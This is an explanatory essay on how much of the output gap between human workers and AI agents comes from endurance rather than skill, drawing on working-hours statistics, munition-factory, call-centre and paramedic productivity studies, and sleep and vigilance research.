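# How much of the gap between human and AI work comes from endurance rather than intelligence

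## What does it mean to separate endurance from intelligence?

Comparisons between artificial intelligence (AI) and human workers usually concern skill, such as whether a system can draft a contract, fix a program or reconcile accounts as well as a trained person. But a worker's yearly output also depends on how long they keep working. The average American with a job works for about a fifth of the hours in a year. The rest is time off, which isn't needed by an AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps with little or no human input between them. Some of the gap between human and machine output would therefore remain even if the machine were no more intelligent than the person.

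Writers on the economics of AI tend to list endurance alongside AI's other advantages. In *AI and the Economy*, Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) treats AI as a kind of synthetic labour that can "operate continuously without fatigue" and that firms can replicate almost instantly, run in many places at once and scale up cheaply. All of these claims may be true, but only the first concerns endurance. The rest concern copying, which works differently and has no obvious upper limit.

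### The accountant and the agent

Suppose an accounting firm sets up an AI agent to do the same work as a competent accountant on its staff. The agent does every task exactly as well and as fast as the accountant does after a full night's sleep. We call this assumption matched capability.

An accountant who works eight hours a day, five days a week, needs three weeks to do a job that takes 120 hours, such as preparing the year-end accounts of a mid-sized company. An AI agent that also needs 120 hours for the job, but works day and night, finishes in five days.

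No real system fits this description. AI agents are far quicker than people at some things and unreliable at others, and nobody would pay for one that read at human pace. But if we hold skill and speed equal, only endurance can explain the difference in output. Endurance has three parts.

Availability is the number of hours in a week or year that a worker can work. Sleep limits the accountant's availability, and so do her contract, the law and her family.

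Stamina is how well a worker's output per hour holds up as the hours accumulate. By the eleventh hour of a busy-season day, the accountant probably gets through fewer entries than she did at nine in the morning, or misses more errors in them. An agent as capable as she is when rested would keep working at that standard throughout.

Continuity means that one worker carries a job to its end without handing it to someone else. The accountant can do this if the client is willing to wait, but her file then sits untouched every night and weekend, which lengthens the elapsed time (the calendar time from the start of the job to its end). If the client will not wait, the firm can have several accountants work on the file in turn. Each change of accountant then requires a handover, in which the unfinished work and everything the last accountant knew about it have to pass to the next. The agent can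 work through the night without handing over the file.

### What endurance leaves out

Speed is how much work gets done in an hour. If a person takes an hour to clear a ledger and an agent takes one minute, the agent's advantage is visible within that minute. Endurance makes no difference over a single hour, but it makes a large difference over a month.

Endurance also differs from running parallel copies, which are several instances of the same AI system working at once. Ten copies running for one day work as many hours as one copy running for ten days, and if the work divides neatly, a firm may not care which it gets. But adding copies is more like hiring ten accountants, who each still go home in the evening, than like having one accountant who can keep working. Finally, endurance is separate from quality, because an agent that works without stopping can still do bad work.

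The most troublesome distinction is between running for a long time and completing a long task. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the AI completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. An agent with a two-hour time horizon could run all year on a queue of short jobs. Given a three-week audit, it would probably lose track of what it had checked or contradict its own earlier findings, and more running time would not help. The accountant who leaves at half past five does not have this problem, because she can pick the file up again the next morning. Staying coherent over a long task is therefore part of capability, not endurance. This makes matched capability a more demanding assumption than it first appears, because the agent has to equal the accountant on the 120-hour job as well as on the ten-minute one.

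### The output identity

These distinctions fit into a short piece of arithmetic. For one worker, human or AI, over any period:

output = hours × output per rested hour × stamina × share of work accepted

Hours are the time the worker actually works. Output per rested hour is how much the worker gets through in an hour when fresh, which reflects speed. Stamina is average output per hour over the whole period divided by output per rested hour, so a worker who never slows down has a stamina of 1. The share of work accepted is the part of the output that a client or supervisor can use, which reflects quality. Tired people make more mistakes, and the simplest way to avoid counting those mistakes twice is to include them in stamina, so that the accepted share describes only rested work.

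The identity describes a single worker, so it has no term for parallel copies. If several copies work without getting in each other's way, the whole product is multiplied by their number. The identity has no term for continuity either. A handover uses up hours while the incoming worker reads the file, and it lowers the accepted share if something goes missing. The identity also measures only how much work is done in a period, not when a particular job is finished, so it leaves out the benefit to a client who gets the accounts in five days instead of three weeks.

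Some invented numbers show how the terms combine. Suppose the accountant works 1,800 hours a year and reconciles 10 accounts in a rested hour, with a stamina of 0.9 and an accepted share of 0.95. She produces 15,390 usable reconciliations a year. An equally capable agent that runs for all 8,760 hours in a year, with a stamina of 1, produces 83,220, which is 5.4 times as many. Hours account for a factor of 4.9 and stamina for a factor of 1.1. Now suppose the agent does useful work for only half the year and is less capable than the accountant, so that reviewers accept only 80% of its work. Its total falls to 35,040, or 2.3 times the accountant's. Because the terms multiply, a low value for any one of them reduces the whole total, however high the others are.

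The identity also explains why a test scored task by task gives an incomplete picture. Such a test grades answers to a fixed set of problems. The grade measures the accepted share, and timing the attempts gives some information about output per rested hour. The test doesn't measure hours, because everyone gets the same number of problems and stops after the last one. It gives little information about stamina, since the people used for comparison usually take it rested. The accountant and the agent would get identical scores, and a benchmark based on those scores would correctly show that the agent performs at human level on each task, even though it would do several times her work over the following year.

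### How many hours people work

The hours factor is an AI worker's available hours divided by a person's working hours over the same period. A week has 168 hours and a standard working week has 40, which gives 4.2. A year has 8,760 hours, and an American worker averages about 1,800, which gives 4.9. The yearly figure is higher mainly because holidays, sick leave and part-time jobs lower the average hours worked.

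The figure of 1,800 comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries. Financial News' *South Korea's annual working hours last year totaled 1,833* (2026) gives the OECD's numbers for 2025. Dividing 8,760 by each number gives a fairly wide range.

| Country | Average hours per worker, 2025 | Hours factor |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 2,205 | 4.0 |
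| South Korea | 1,833 | 4.8 |
| United States | 1,800 | 4.9 |
| OECD average | 1,736 | 5.0 |
| Australia | 1,633 | 5.4 |
| Japan | 1,598 | 5.5 |
| United Kingdom | 1,533 | 5.7 |
| France | 1,498 | 5.8 |
| Germany | 1,332 | 6.6 |

The same agent would match the hours of 4.0 average workers in Mexico and 6.6 in Germany. The OECD's *Hours worked* includes part-time and part-year workers, the self-employed and unpaid overtime, and excludes time off for holidays, sickness and parental leave. A country with many part-timers will show a low average even if its full-time staff work long weeks, so the German 6.6 should not be read as a figure for full-time workers. The OECD also warns that the data suit comparisons over time but not comparisons of levels between countries, because national sources and methods differ.

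An independent survey provides a good check on the US figure. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics asks people to account for everything they did on the previous day, and it found that employed Americans worked an average of 5.02 hours a day in 2025, counting weekends, holidays and days off. That comes to about 1,830 hours a year and an hours factor of 4.8, within 2% of the OECD's count.

Full-time workers put in more hours. In 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2025), 87% of them worked on an average weekday, for 8.4 hours, and 29% worked on an average weekend day, for 5.6 hours. That comes to just under 40 hours a week, so the textbook ratio of 4.2 fits a full-time American fairly well. It is also a better guide for the accountant in the thought experiment than 4.9, which is the average for everyone who has a job.

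One could also average over a much larger group of people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) reports that Americans aged 15 and above, including students and the retired, worked an average of 3.0 hours a day in 2025. An AI running 24 hours a day would work 8 times as long. This ratio compares an AI with an average member of the population, which is of some interest for questions about the size of the whole workforce but not useful to an employer deciding between an agent and an employee.

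The diaries also show how much of the factor is due to sleep. Americans aged 15 and over slept 9.03 hours a day in 2025. Someone who slept that long and worked the rest of the time would work about 15 hours a day, 3.0 times what employed people work. Giving up sleep as well would multiply the total by a further 1.6. So evenings, weekends and holidays contribute more to the hours factor than nights do. The sleep figure includes people without jobs, who probably sleep longer than those with them, so the contribution of sleep is probably even smaller. Biology sets a minimum for the hours factor, and most of the rest reflects what people want and what their employers and laws allow.

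The hours factor, which is the number of hours in a year divided by the hours a person works, has risen considerably in Japan. JILPT's *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026), which reprints an OECD series, shows that the average Japanese worker went from 2,093 hours in 1985 to 1,617 in 2024. For a machine that never stops, that raises the factor from 4.2 to 5.4. American hours fell much less, from 1,882 to 1,796. The OECD (2026) estimates that hours across its member countries fell by about 0.24% a year between 2023 and 2025, a little slower than before the pandemic, and cites European evidence that workers' preferences explain the decline more than regulation does. At that rate the hours factor rises by 2% to 3% a decade, which matters little compared with changes in AI.

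### Why 4.9 is a ceiling

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, had already made the argument from hours in 2024, in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours titled *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. Shulman pointed out that an AI working all 8,760 hours of the year at $100 an hour does close to a million dollars' worth of work ($876,000). That is about 4.9 times the $180,000 a person earns at the same wage working average American hours.

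Shulman then estimated that the solar energy within reach on Earth could run the equivalent of 50,000 human brains for every living person, and valued the labour of those 50,000 at more than $50 billion a year. Nearly all of that value comes from copying, which contributes a factor of 50,000, while longer hours contribute a factor of 4.9. The hourly wage he started from was already that of highly skilled people. His conclusion may be right, but it depends little on how many hours the AIs work.

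The hours term can contribute a factor of at most 4.9 when an agent is compared with an average American worker, because one agent cannot run for more than the whole year. Better stamina could raise the agent's total output above 4.9 times the person's, as it did in the invented example. The figure is not an estimate of extra output, because it counts every available hour as useful work that the firm would otherwise have gone without.

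That assumption can fail because other people can work the night shift. Hospitals and power stations run around the clock with staff who each work about 40 hours a week. An employer who already does this gains no extra operating hours from an agent that can work continuously. The case for using the agent then depends on its cost or on the handovers it avoids.

An agent may also stop because it has finished the job, got stuck, or needs a permission that nobody is awake to give. Some of the hours it does work go into output that people have to throw away. The identity should use the hours an agent actually works, and the hours it is available are only an upper limit on that number.

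People must also check the work, at least where mistakes are expensive, as in accounting. A reviewer who works 1,800 hours a year can keep up with an agent that runs for 8,760 only if checking an hour of the agent's work takes about 12 minutes or less. If it takes half an hour, the reviewer can check only 3,600 of the agent's hours, and the effective hours factor falls to 2.0, before deducting the reviewer's own time.

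## How much does output per hour fall as people work longer?

The hours factor treats a person's tenth hour of work in a day as equal to the first, and the stamina term corrects for any slowing down. To measure stamina, researchers need records of the same people doing the same job for different lengths of time, with countable output. Such records are scarce because most employees work similar hours each week and few produce anything easy to count. The best evidence comes from factories, a call centre and an ambulance service.

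### British munition workers

When war broke out in 1914, the British government suspended its limits on hours in munition plants. Many men then worked 70 to 90 hours a week, and most of the women in one survey worked more than 60. In 1915 the Ministry of Munitions appointed a committee to advise it on fatigue and hours. Horace Vernon, a physiologist, collected weekly records for the committee at a large factory in the Midlands. Pencavel (2014) analysed those records with modern statistical methods in *The Productivity of Working Hours*.

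The data consist of 122 weekly observations, each giving the average hours and output of one of four groups. A hundred women turned the bodies of fuzes, 40 women milled screw threads, 56 men did the heavy work of sizing fuze bodies, and 15 youths bored caps. Vernon counted only hours of actual work, leaving out meals, absences and time spent setting up machines. These hours ranged from 24 to 72.5 a week, with a mean of 51. Most munition workers earned piece rates, so the factory had a reason to count output carefully and the workers had a reason to keep it up. The workers did not know anyone would study the wage sheets.

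Pencavel fitted a curve that could change shape at 49 hours a week. Below 49 hours, a 10% longer week produced about 10% more output. Above 49, it produced only about 1.7% more, an estimate barely distinguishable from zero. Total output peaked at about 63 hours.

The table below uses his curve, with output per hour in a 48-hour week as the rested rate. Stamina is average output per hour relative to that rate.

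| Hours worked in the week | Output (48-hour week = 100) | Stamina |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 83 | 1.00 |
| 48 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 56 | 113 | 0.97 |
| 60 | 116 | 0.93 |
| 63 | 117 | 0.89 |
| 70 | 113 | 0.77 |

A factory worker who went from 48 hours a week to 60 worked 25% longer and produced 16% more. At 70 hours she produced about as much as at 56, so the extra 14 hours added almost nothing. Average output per hour falls slowly because it includes the more productive hours earlier in the week. By the sixtieth hour, another hour of work added only about a fifth as much output as an hour in a normal week.

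### Seven days instead of six

The committee had been especially critical of Sunday work. Pencavel tested its view by comparing weeks with the same total hours, with and without a day of rest, and found that output was about 10% lower without one. He calculated that a 48-hour week of six eight-hour days produced 1.4% more than a 70-hour week of seven ten-hour days.

If so, an untiring worker who kept up the 48-hour pace for 70 hours would produce 70/48, or 1.46, times the output of the 48-hour week. That is about 48% more than the real worker produced in the same 70 hours.

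But the 1.4% does not follow from the estimates Pencavel gives as its basis. Those estimates, which include a separate term for Sunday work, imply that the forty-ninth hour adds 144 units of output, the next 21 hours add 1,392 in total, and working on Sunday subtracts 858. The 70-hour week therefore produces 678 units more than the 48-hour week, an increase of about a tenth. With this figure, the untiring worker's advantage falls from 48% to about a third, and the real worker's stamina on the 70-hour schedule rises from 0.68 to about 0.75.

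The 1.4% probably comes from mixing two sets of estimates, since subtracting the Sunday loss from the curve in the table above gives exactly that figure. But Pencavel fitted that curve without a term for Sunday work, so its decline at long hours already includes some of the harm from missing a rest day, and the subtraction counts that harm twice. A third is therefore the better figure. By either figure, the last 22 hours of the 70-hour week added little output for the time worked.

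### How far the munition results can be trusted

The sample is small. Three-quarters of the weeks were about 56 hours or shorter, and only a few were longer than the 63 hours at which output peaked, so the fall in output beyond that peak may not be real. Pencavel himself prefers the cautious reading that output hardly responded to extra time above 60 hours.

Wartime conditions could have pushed the results either way. People making shells for an army that included their brothers and husbands may have worked through tiredness that would have slowed them in peacetime. But the war also removed a common distortion, which was that pieceworkers in British industry often held their output down for fear that employers would cut the rate if they earned too much. A 1915 law banned such restrictions in munition plants, and the investigators found none in these workshops.

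The records also cover only people who were at work. Thomas Loveday, another of the committee's investigators, concluded from factory sickness rates that long hours and Sunday work were bad for health. Workers who fell ill from long hours dropped out of the output figures. Those who remained were hardier, so the figures probably understate fatigue. Counts of finished fuzes also leave out the harm done by accidents. Pencavel cites a study of more than 10,000 American workers in which those who worked at least 12 hours a day had a 37% higher injury rate than others.

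Some of the short weeks were short because of holidays, but others were short because materials had run out. If shortages also slowed the work that did go ahead, output per hour in those weeks would look too low, which could hide a real benefit from shorter hours. The economist Edward Denison guessed in 1962 that cutting a 40-hour week by 10% would reduce output by only 6%. The munition data suggest a loss of the full 10%, but they do not rule out a loss between 6% and 10%.

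The evidence also doesn't establish 49 hours as a general limit. Pencavel chose it partly because the 48-hour week became standard soon after the war, though it also fitted the data better than the alternatives he tried. He found no such threshold among 43 women who did one of the hardest jobs in shell-making, cutting the ends off heavy forgings. Their average weeks ranged from 25 to 63 hours, and their output rose roughly in proportion to hours throughout that range.

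Even these women tired during the day. Ethel Osborne, who had supervised a munitions factory, recorded how many shells groups of them finished in each hour of a shift that included 10.5 hours of work. They alternated weeks of day and night work, and their output was no lower at night. Pencavel estimates that hourly output rose for the first four or five hours, then fell to roughly a quarter below its peak by the end of the shift. Average hourly output over the whole shift was about 7% below the best hour. Over the first eight hours it was only about 3% below, and part of that shortfall came from the slow start rather than tiredness.

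Weekly totals can hide this pattern. If every day has the same slow start and tired finish, five days produce five times as much as one, so output looks proportional to hours even though output per hour changes during each day.

### A Dutch call centre

*Working Hours and Productivity* (Collewet and Sauermann, 2017) uses far more data, from a job more like modern office work. It covers 332 people who answered customers' calls for a mobile phone company in the Netherlands between mid-2008 and the first week of 2010. The data span 33,123 working days and include the number of calls each person took and their average time per call.

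Collewet and Sauermann found that among call-centre workers, 1% more time on the phone led to only about 0.9% more calls. They compared each worker's results across different days, and adjusted for the time of day, the day of the week and the team. A planning department set the workers' hours from forecasts of customer calls. This matters because people who choose their own hours may stay late on days when they feel well, which would make long days look more productive than they are.

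At that rate, a person who works a shift twice as long handles 2^0.9, or 1.87, times as many calls. That is 7% fewer than if their pace hadn't changed. If we count the person as rested during the shorter shift, their stamina over the longer one is 0.93.

Applying this to a full-time job is risky. Most of the staff were part-timers who spent an average of 4.6 hours a day on calls. Doubling that gives 9.2 hours, but the longest day in the data was 7.7. The formula also assigns the same 7% loss to every doubling, so going from eight hours to 16 would cause the same loss as going from two to four. Osborne's shell workers slowed down more sharply late in the shift, and call handlers might too. The centre's managers suspected this and preferred to offer part-time contracts, although they had never measured the effect. Collewet and Sauermann looked for a point where the decline steepened and found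 none within the range of their data.

The loss also depended on workers' experience. When shifts doubled in length, people in their first year handled about 9% fewer calls than expected, and those with more experience handled about 5% fewer. Experience may make the work less tiring, or the people who found it exhausting may have left.

Counting breaks as working time made an even bigger difference. The fall in output per hour almost vanished when Collewet and Sauermann replaced time on the phone with time at the workplace, including lunch and training. They regard that measure as misleading because it counts recovery as work. But employers usually schedule whole shifts, so a comparison between an AI agent and an employee's full day at the office should probably leave out most of the 7%.

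Longer days did not reduce the quality of the calls. With each extra hour, the share of customers who rang again within a week fell by half a percentage point, from an average of 16%. Staff also had to make fewer follow-up calls. They may have learned during the day how to fix that day's problems, or they may have slowed down to take more care. If they took more care, fatigue did not cause all of the lost speed, and a larger share of their work would have been accepted, making up for part of the loss.

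Long hours may also lower productivity in later weeks. Pencavel (2016), in *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours*, went back to the munition workers to examine whether a long week left them too little time to recover before the next one. Collewet and Sauermann report that he found lower productivity in the weeks that followed. They looked for a similar effect from one day to the next in the call centre and found none, which makes sense if people who work fewer than five hours a day on the phone recover overnight. A stamina figure based on a single week is probably too high for people on very long schedules.

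### Ambulance crews on 24-hour shifts

Brachet, David and Drechsler (2012), in *The Effect of Shift Structure on Performance*, studied paramedics who sometimes worked for a whole day and night, unlike the workers in the munition plants and the call centre. They used records of about 743,000 emergencies that 2,381 paramedics attended in Mississippi between 2001 and 2005. Nearly all the paramedics worked both long shifts, typically of about 24 hours, and shorter ones of up to 12.

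Long shifts usually began in the morning, so their final hours fell between midnight and 7 a.m. Emergencies at that time differ from daytime ones, and everyone is slower in the dark. Brachet and colleagues therefore measured how much each paramedic's performance changed late at night on a long shift, and subtracted the same paramedic's change on short shifts covering the same hours.

By this measure, injured patients took 2.26 minutes longer to reach hospital when the paramedic was near the end of a long shift. That is about 6% of the average time from dispatch to hospital, which was about 36 minutes. The delay was 0.79 minutes, or about 2%, for medical emergencies such as heart attacks and strokes. The paramedics also performed 8.5% fewer procedures on injured patients, and each procedure took 24 seconds longer. Brachet and colleagues used another study's estimate of how slower responses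 affect survival to calculate that the delay in reaching injured patients would raise deaths within 30 days by 0.76%.

Part of this gap comes from the daytime, when the same paramedics were faster on long shifts than on short ones, perhaps because they had come in better rested. The method counts the loss of that lead as part of the decline. At the same hours of the night, they took about 1.3 minutes longer with injured patients on long shifts than on short ones, and less than 10 seconds longer with medical patients. When Brachet and colleagues compared only shifts that followed similar amounts of time off, most of the delay for injured patients remained, but the drop in the number of procedures disappeared.

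The crews could also sleep between calls during the 24 hours, and some of the delay in reaching patients may have come from waking up. The trade news site EMS1 describes a more recent study in which ambulance staff slept for an average of 3.4 hours on shift, and slept more on longer shifts. We can therefore learn little from these crews about how someone would perform if they had to reconcile accounts for 24 hours without stopping. The results do show that trained people can keep up most of their speed on short, urgent tasks for far longer than a normal working day.

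### Offices and the four-day week

Evidence on office work is much weaker, because nobody can count a lawyer's or a manager's output the way Vernon counted fuzes. Most of the evidence comes from trials of shorter hours at full pay. The study protocol *Assessing health, wellbeing, and working life impacts of a 4-day week* (2026) describes the usual aim as "100–80–100", or 100% of the previous performance in 80% of the hours for 100% of the pay. A firm that achieves this raises its output per hour by 25%.

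Perpetual Guardian, a New Zealand firm that manages wills and trusts, cut its working week from 37.5 hours to 30, and the Economic Research Council's *chart of the week week 8 2019* (2019) reports that output stayed the same. If tiredness were the whole explanation, the fifth day had added nothing to output, and stamina over the longer week was only 0.8, meaning that employees averaged 80% of their rested output per hour. An agent that worked all 168 hours of the week at the rested pace would then produce 5.6 times as much as an employee on the longer week, rather than the 4.5 times expected from the difference in hours alone.

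Tiredness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Perpetual Guardian's managers worked with staff on plans to maintain or improve productivity, which may have helped as much as the extra day off. People can cut meetings and idle time to earn a free day, which raises output per hour without making anyone less tired. Evidence from the munition plants and the call centre also suggests that a fifth day of work adds output. At the plants, output rose in proportion to hours up to 49 a week, and at the call centre, fatigue only slightly reduced the output of each extra hour.

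Larger trials have mostly measured how employees felt. The review *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours* (2026) covers an Icelandic trial in which about 2,500 people went from 40 hours a week to 35 or 36. People reported better health and less stress in surveys taken afterward than in those taken before. A British trial in 2022 cut the week from five days to four for about 2,900 people at 61 companies. It had no comparison group, and the number of survey respondents fell from 1,967 at the start to 1,682 at the end.

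A multi-country trial published in 2025 ran for six months at 141 organisations. It too relied on what employees reported about themselves, such as their burnout and job satisfaction. The scheduling company Soon, in *Does an extra hour of work produce an extra hour of output?*, notes that the researchers themselves think their results probably overstate the fall in burnout. Employees who want to keep their extra day off have a reason to give favourable answers. The trial is decent evidence that employees like a four-day week, but it cannot show how much they produced per hour before and after.

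In 1893 William Mather cut the week at his Salford Iron Works from 53 hours to 48 and declared the change a success. Most private employers doubted the result, and there is still reason to doubt a comparison of one firm before and after a popular reform. Studies that follow many firms over time avoid some of the problems with single-firm comparisons. According to Collewet and Sauermann, these studies tend to find that output is roughly proportional to hours, which makes a large fatigue effect unlikely at ordinary schedules.

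### Stamina in a normal week

For people who work up to about 48 hours a week, stamina is probably between 0.93 and 1.00. The low end comes from doubling a shift in the call centre, and the high end from the munition workers' weekly totals. Osborne's hourly counts suggest about 0.97 for an eight-hour day. The range is least certain for demanding mental work, which none of these studies measured directly. For a tired accountant, stamina could be 0.9.

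The fall in output per hour adds little to an AI agent's advantage. Dividing the full-time hours factor of 4.2 by a stamina of 0.93 raises that advantage to 4.5. Nearly all of the gap comes from hours that people do not work.

This is partly because normal schedules end before fatigue reduces output much. The munition workers' output stopped rising in proportion to their hours at about 48 hours a week, and the 48-hour week spread through much of the industrial world soon after the First World War. Many people now work far fewer hours than that. Free evenings and weekends make the hours factor high, but they also keep stamina close to 1, so a person who gave them up to work longer would produce less per hour.

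Working 70 hours a week instead of 48, Sundays included, would have closed very little of the gap between a munition worker and an agent running all week at a rested worker's pace. The agent would produce 3.5 times as much as a worker on 48 hours and about 3.2 times as much as a worker on 70. It runs only 2.4 times as many hours as the 70-hour worker, but it also produces about a third more per hour because that worker is tired.

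## How much do sleep loss, night work and long watches lower performance?

A person trying to keep up with an agent that runs all 168 hours of a week would have to give up sleep or move it to the daytime. Laboratory experiments suggest that either choice badly damages attention. Studies of people in real jobs mostly find much smaller losses in output, though they also find more accidents at night.

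### Why people perform worst before dawn

Two processes largely determine how alert a person is. One is the pressure to sleep, which builds during waking hours and falls during sleep. The other is the body clock, a small region of the brain that keeps a rhythm of about 24 hours. Sleep researchers call this the two-process model. In *The two‐process model of sleep regulation*, Borbély (2022) describes how experiments on sleep-deprived animals led him to it.

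During the day, sleep pressure rises, but so does the clock's push towards wakefulness, so alertness stays fairly steady (Van Dongen and Dinges, 2005, *Sleep, Circadian Rhythms, and Psychomotor Vigilance*). At night the clock's push weakens, while sleep pressure keeps growing in anyone still awake. Early versions of the two-process model placed the clock's strongest push in the afternoon. *Human data at odds and in confirmation of the two-process model* (Dijk, 2026), a review of 40 years of experiments, places it at about 10 p.m. and the weakest at about 6 a.m.

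A person awake at 6 a.m. has usually either just got up or been up all night, which makes it hard to separate the effect of time awake from that of the body clock. To separate them, researchers have volunteers live in a laboratory on artificial days that the body clock cannot follow. In one experiment each "day" lasted almost 43 hours, with about 29 hours awake and 14 in bed. Over several weeks, each point in the volunteers' body-clock cycle coincided with many different lengths of time awake.

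On a test of matching digits to symbols, the two processes together lowered the volunteers' scores more than their separate effects would suggest. At 10 p.m., people who had been awake for 25 hours did only slightly worse than usual. At 6 a.m., people who had been awake for five to ten hours did fairly well, but those who had been awake for 20 to 25 hours did very badly. Dijk adds that a run of short nights makes this worse.

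Many night workers go to bed when they get home in the morning. The body clock is by then starting to promote wakefulness, so their sleep tends to break up after a few hours and they start the next night with some sleep pressure left over. Sleeping through the afternoon and getting up at 9 p.m. would, in theory, avoid most of this problem.

People who have slept properly perform fairly steadily during the day. In *Neurobehavioral functions and sleep architecture during polyphasic and monophasic short sleep schedules*, the well-rested volunteers' performance stayed largely stable over 16 hours awake, which agrees with the small losses that Pencavel and others found in normal working weeks. The volunteers on short sleep were less vigilant and slower in the early morning, after 21 hours awake.

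### Two weeks of short nights

The best-known experiment on chronic sleep loss was published in 2003. Van Dongen and Dinges report that 34 healthy young adults lived in a laboratory for 20 days. On 14 of those nights, 13 people had four hours in bed, 13 had six hours, and the other eight people had eight hours. Every two hours while awake, they took a set of tests, including a ten-minute one in which they pressed a button whenever a signal appeared. A response that took half a second or longer counted as a lapse.

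Lapses stayed rare in the eight-hour group but kept increasing in the other two groups for the whole two weeks. By the end, people with four hours in bed lapsed almost as often as another group did in the daytime during 88 hours without sleep. Their own ratings of sleepiness rose in the first few days and then barely changed, so they were mostly unaware of how much worse their performance had become.

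The same people also did sums, and these results matter more for office work. The eight-hour group got steadily faster with practice. The six-hour group improved less, and the four-hour group hardly improved, though it completed no fewer correct sums than at the start. If the accountant from the thought experiment slept four hours a night, she might keep up her old pace on familiar work but fail to get better at anything new. Van Dongen and Dinges could not tell whether short sleep prevented people from learning or only from showing what they had learned. Two full nights of recovery did not close the gap, which is some evidence that short sleep affected learning.

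It is less certain how far the damage accumulates. *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery (2003)* covers 66 volunteers who spent three, five, seven or nine hours in bed each night for a week. Lapses rose steadily in the three-hour group. With five or seven hours in bed, reaction speed fell at first and then seemed to level off, so moderately short nights may lower performance without lowering it further every day.

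Sleep loss lowers performance less on complex tasks than on simple ones. Dijk reports that a week of six hours in bed impaired alertness and attention more than working memory, which is the ability to hold information in mind while using it. In brain scans during a night without sleep, activity changed in more than 40 brain areas while people did a simple attention task, but in only one while they did a difficult memory task. A demanding task may help people stay engaged.

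### Hours awake compared with alcohol

Dawson and Reid (1997), in *Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment*, compared the effects of sleep loss and alcohol, a comparison that safety campaigns still use. They kept 40 people awake for 28 hours, and on another occasion gave the same people alcohol every half hour until their blood alcohol reached 0.10%. Both times the volunteers repeatedly did a tracking task that tested hand-eye coordination. According to Tewari, Soliz and colleagues (2011), in *Does our sleep debt affect patients’ safety?*, people did as badly after 17 hours awake as at 0.05% blood alcohol, and as badly after 24 hours as at 0.10%.

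Scores fell modestly, by roughly 6% at a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, where many countries ban driving, and roughly 12% at 0.10%. A clerk who works 12% more slowly still does most of a night's work, though a driver who reacts 12% worse is dangerous.

The exact equivalence between hours awake and drinks is doubtful, because researchers have criticized the method behind it. *Qualitative similarities in cognitive impairment associated with 24 h of sustained wakefulness* (Falleti, Maruff and colleagues, 2003) points out that people improve at these tests with practice, which can hide part of the decline. It also criticizes the statistic that earlier researchers used to measure change. *Fatigue-related impairment in the speed, accuracy and variability of psychomotor performance* (Maruff, Falleti and colleagues, 2005) accepts the comparison with alcohol as reasonable in principle but calls the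 statistics in three such studies flawed.

Tiredness can impair a task that needs fast reactions more than alcohol does. In *The impact of sleep deprivation and alcohol on driving*, volunteers in a simulator took 0.63 seconds longer to brake and change lanes when short of sleep, and 0.12 seconds longer when drunk. After coffee, the sleepy drivers felt less impaired but drove worse.

### Accidents on the night shift

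Comparing a factory's day and night shifts doesn't easily show whether night work causes mistakes, because the work itself often differs. The night shift may get long, simple production runs, for example, or have fewer supervisors. In a 2003 review, Simon Folkard and Philip Tucker therefore looked for studies in which the work was about equally dangerous at all hours. *Toward a “Risk Index” to Assess Work Schedules* (Folkard and Lombardi, 2004) restates the main results. Compared with morning shifts, accidents and injuries were 18% more frequent on afternoon shifts and 30% more frequent on night shifts.

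Risk also rose over consecutive shifts. Folkard and Lombardi estimate that the first night shift carries 19% more risk than the first day shift. Multiplying that figure by the increases they report for later nights gives the last column below.

| Shift in a row | Risk on day shifts (first day = 1) | Risk on night shifts (first day = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 1.19 |
| Second | 1.02 | 1.26 |
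| Third | 1.07 | 1.39 |
| Fourth | 1.17 | 1.62 |

The steeper rise at night would make sense if night workers sleep badly during the day and stay tired from one night to the next. But the data cover only about four nights, and Folkard and Lombardi acknowledge that risk might fall again over a longer run.

Longer shifts also carry more risk per hour. Average hourly risk was 13% higher over a ten-hour shift than over an eight-hour one, and 27% higher over a 12-hour shift. For the 12-hour average to be that high, the last four hours must carry about 80% more risk per hour than the first eight.

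Sleepiness alone does not explain these patterns. The body clock supports wakefulness more strongly in the afternoon than in the morning, yet afternoon shifts had more accidents. In one engineering plant, injuries doubled during each two-hour stretch of work between breaks, equally by day and by night. Some of what people call fatigue may go away after a ten-minute break, which an employer can provide without hiring anyone or buying an AI agent.

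Shift workers do slightly worse than day workers on most tests of thinking. *Neurocognitive impairment in night and shift workers*, a 2022 meta-analysis by Vlasak, Dujlovic and Barth, pooled 18 studies of about 18,800 people. Shift workers scored roughly 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations lower on working memory, vigilance, visual attention and processing speed. The gap was much larger, at almost 0.9, on cognitive control, which includes holding back a wrong response. The studies were observational, and shift workers differ from other workers in education, health and income, so some of the gap probably existed before they started shift work.

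### Night output in the munition factories

The clearest evidence on output at night again comes from the First World War. Pencavel reports that the committee on munition workers' health distinguished between two ways of staffing the night shift. Some factories switched the same people between days and nights every week or fortnight, while others had some people who worked only nights.

When workers alternated between day and night shifts, the committee found no significant difference in output, and if anything the night figures were slightly better. The output of women who worked nights continuously was "very unfavourable" compared with that of day workers. The committee blamed poor daytime sleep, an explanation that fits the two-process model.

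The result for alternating shifts is more reliable because it compares people with themselves. Women who worked only nights may have differed from the day workers in other ways, such as having children to look after in the daytime. A week or fortnight of nights should have been long enough for sleep loss to build up, but any loss of attention did not reduce the number of shells these workers finished. It probably helped that they were on piece rates and doing active work they knew well.

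### Watching for rare signals

Some jobs consist mainly of waiting for something to happen. During the Second World War, radar operators on British anti-submarine aircraft seemed to miss more contacts as their watch went on, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test to find out why. Volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in small, regular steps and had to press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance, which it did occasionally.

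In *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948), Mackworth reported that people watching a pointer missed about 16% of its double jumps in the first half hour and between 26% and 28% in each of the next three half hours. Most of this fall, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement, happens early. It happens to rested people in the daytime, so it is separate from sleep loss. The decline did not appear when people alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. A telephone call in the middle of the watch, asking them to try harder, restored their performance for a while.

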